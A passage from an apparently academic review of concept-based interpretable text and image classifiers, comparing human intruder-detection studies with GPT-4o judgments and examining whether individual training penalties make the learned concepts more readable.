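where $M$ is the number of concepts, $A_m$ lists concept $m$'s attention to each word in a text, and $S_m$ contains 1 for the words that the language model marked and 0 for the rest. The mean runs over the marked texts in a batch. The factor $\beta_m$ is larger for concepts that are more active and have larger weights in the classifier, so the most influential concepts face the strongest pressure to be readable.

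Suppose a concept gives the words "crisp", "citrus", "aroma" and "Tuesday" attention of 0.1, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. If the summary is "smell", the language model might mark them 0, 1, 1 and 0. The squared differences add up to 0.55, of which "Tuesday" contributes 0.49, so training mainly reduces the concept's attention to that word. If GPT-4o finds no relation at all, every entry of $S_m$ becomes 0 and the penalty pushes the concept's attention toward 0 for every word. The process repeats until the summaries stop changing, which took at most three rounds.

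Wang also tried continuing the training with only the two ordinary penalties. On some datasets, this made the concepts less readable by the automatic measures. Wang's explanation is that texts with different meanings can have similar vectors, so pulling those vectors closer together mixes the meanings further. This is a good argument for adding a signal from outside the network. The whole procedure needed about 22% more computing resources than Cockatiel, the strongest rival method, but the finished classifier runs without a language model.

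People then tried to pick the intruder out of four texts, where chance accuracy is 25%. With ECO-Concept's concepts, they were right between 70% and 90% of the time on the seven datasets, and ECO-Concept had the highest accuracy on each. Wang tested every concept, so the results don't depend on which concepts were selected. Each percentage is based on 60 answers, from 20 concepts and three people per question. ECO-Concept led the next-best method by one answer on a dataset of Twitter posts, but by six or more on four of the seven datasets.

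A prediction task gave a less clear result. Participants first classified 20 beer reviews and 20 news articles unaided, then used an explanation to predict the model's answer. With the method's explanations, their accuracy rose from 80.8% to 98.3% on beer and from 70.8% to 86.7% on news. With Cockatiel's, it rose to 96.7% and 83.3%, a difference of one or two answers out of 60. The explanations showed how much each concept favoured each class, so participants could have relied on those numbers. Their confidence rose slightly on news but fell on beer, from 4.52 to 4.45 out of 5.

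### Whether a language model is a fair substitute

Wang asked 42 people to rate GPT-4o's summaries and 21 to rate the marked words. On a scale from 1 to 5, average agreement was between 4.1 and 4.7 on every dataset. People found the language model's answers reasonable after reading them, but they might not have reached the same answers on their own, since a plausible summary can make a loose set of excerpts look coherent. The people who rated the marked words also saw only concepts that GPT-4o had already judged meaningful.

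A stronger check is to compare people and a language model on the same concepts. Wang reports how often people found the intruder and the share of each method's concepts that a language model rated as meaningful. Averaged over the seven datasets, the two measures rank the methods in the same order. But on SciCite, a set of citations from scientific papers, ECO-Concept comes first on both measures, while its three rivals rank in opposite orders.

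| Method | Meaningful to the language model, average | Intruder found by people, average | Meaningful to the language model, SciCite | Intruder found by people, SciCite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECO-Concept | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| Cockatiel | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.35 | 0.68 |
| Concept-Shap | 0.46 | 0.59 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| ProtoTEx | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.35 |

On SciCite, the language model scored ProtoTEx's concepts as slightly more meaningful than Cockatiel's, while people did almost twice as well with Cockatiel's. The language model's scores differ by only two concepts out of 20 per method, which may be noise, but they still don't show the clear difference in the human results. A language model therefore seems good enough for comparing methods over many datasets, but not for deciding between two versions of a model on one dataset.

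A language model may well also judge the summaries differently from lay participants. It may recognise patterns in scientific prose that they miss, or accept a technical summary that means nothing to them. Newer models than GPT-4o would probably write better summaries, but their greater knowledge could make them less like ordinary readers. If the summaries are intended for doctors, the participants should be doctors too.

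When a language model judges the concepts during training, the classifier learns concepts that suit that model, so a high score from the same model afterwards is poor evidence that people can read them. ECO-Concept's human results are valuable for this reason. A designer who cannot run a human study should at least use a different language model for the final test.

The method could also suppress discoveries. If materials scientists would recognise a new geometric pattern but the language model finds no relation among its examples, the penalty pushes that concept towards zero. De Santis and colleagues similarly point out that naming concepts with vision-language models may work least well in fields those models have learned little about. Unsupervised concepts are most useful in those same fields, so it would be safer there to set aside the concepts that the language model rejects for an expert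 to review.

### Removing one penalty

To learn whether a penalty makes concepts more readable, researchers have to change only that penalty and ask people about both sets of concepts. None of these human studies does this fully, though three experiments come close.

| Experiment | What changes | Who or what judges the result |
|---|---|---|
| ConRAT, without one diversity penalty | A single penalty | Comparison with sentences that people had already marked |
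| ECO-Concept, without consistency or distinctiveness | A single penalty | A language model |
| CEDAR, without the learned rotation | A component of the method | People, who rate captions |
| BotCL against marked regions and scribbles | The source of the regions | People |
| LCBM against BotCL | The whole model | People |
| ConRAT and ECO-Concept against their rivals | The whole model | People |

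Removing either of ConRAT's diversity penalties made its spans match the marked sentences much less well. This is good evidence that both penalties bring its concepts closer to categories that people use. It does not show that people can read the concepts, because the annotators who marked the sentences never saw the model's output. Antognini and Faltings could have tested this by showing spans from the models missing a penalty to the same workers who guessed the aspects.

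Wang's experiment has a reader, but an artificial one. The language model judged how many concepts were meaningful and how many were distinct from the others. The averages over the seven datasets are:

| Penalties used in training | Meaningful | Distinct |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Consistency only | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Distinctiveness only | 0.48 | 0.49 |

Each penalty seems to make concepts both more meaningful and more distinct. The consistency penalty had more effect on meaning and the distinctiveness penalty had more effect on distinctness, as hoped. But much of the distinctiveness penalty's effect on meaning comes from SciCite, where removing the penalty lowered the share of meaningful concepts from 0.55 to 0.15. On the other six datasets, the average fell only from 0.63 to 0.59. The language model's ranking of methods also differed most from people's on SciCite, so this result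 particularly needs a human check.

In CEDAR's third study, 21 people rated captions for ten images on a three-point scale. The captions came from the full vectors, from CEDAR's few strongest coordinates, and from the few strongest coordinates without the rotation. People mostly gave the lowest rating to the captions made without the rotation, and rated CEDAR's almost as highly as those from the full vectors. Kubaty and colleagues have therefore shown that the rotation preserves information when only a few coordinates remain. But the judges never saw the coordinates, and a caption can be accurate even if no one could name the coordinates behind it.

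The missing experiment would be inexpensive. A designer could train the bird classifier with five seeds, each once with the penalty and once without it, and draw ten concepts at random from each of the ten models. If ten people each answered one intruder question about each of the 100 concepts, the study would have 1,000 answers. At 30 seconds per answer and the $10.50 an hour that Wang paid, wages would total about $90. Participants should not know which model a concept came from, and the intruders should come from the most similar concept in the same model. The comparison should use the average for each training run, because answers about concepts from the same run are not independent.

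When testing a locality penalty, half of the participants should see the photographs without highlights. A compact highlight shows people where to look, which may make even a poor concept seem clear. If the penalty helps only participants who see the highlights, it has improved the display more than the concept.
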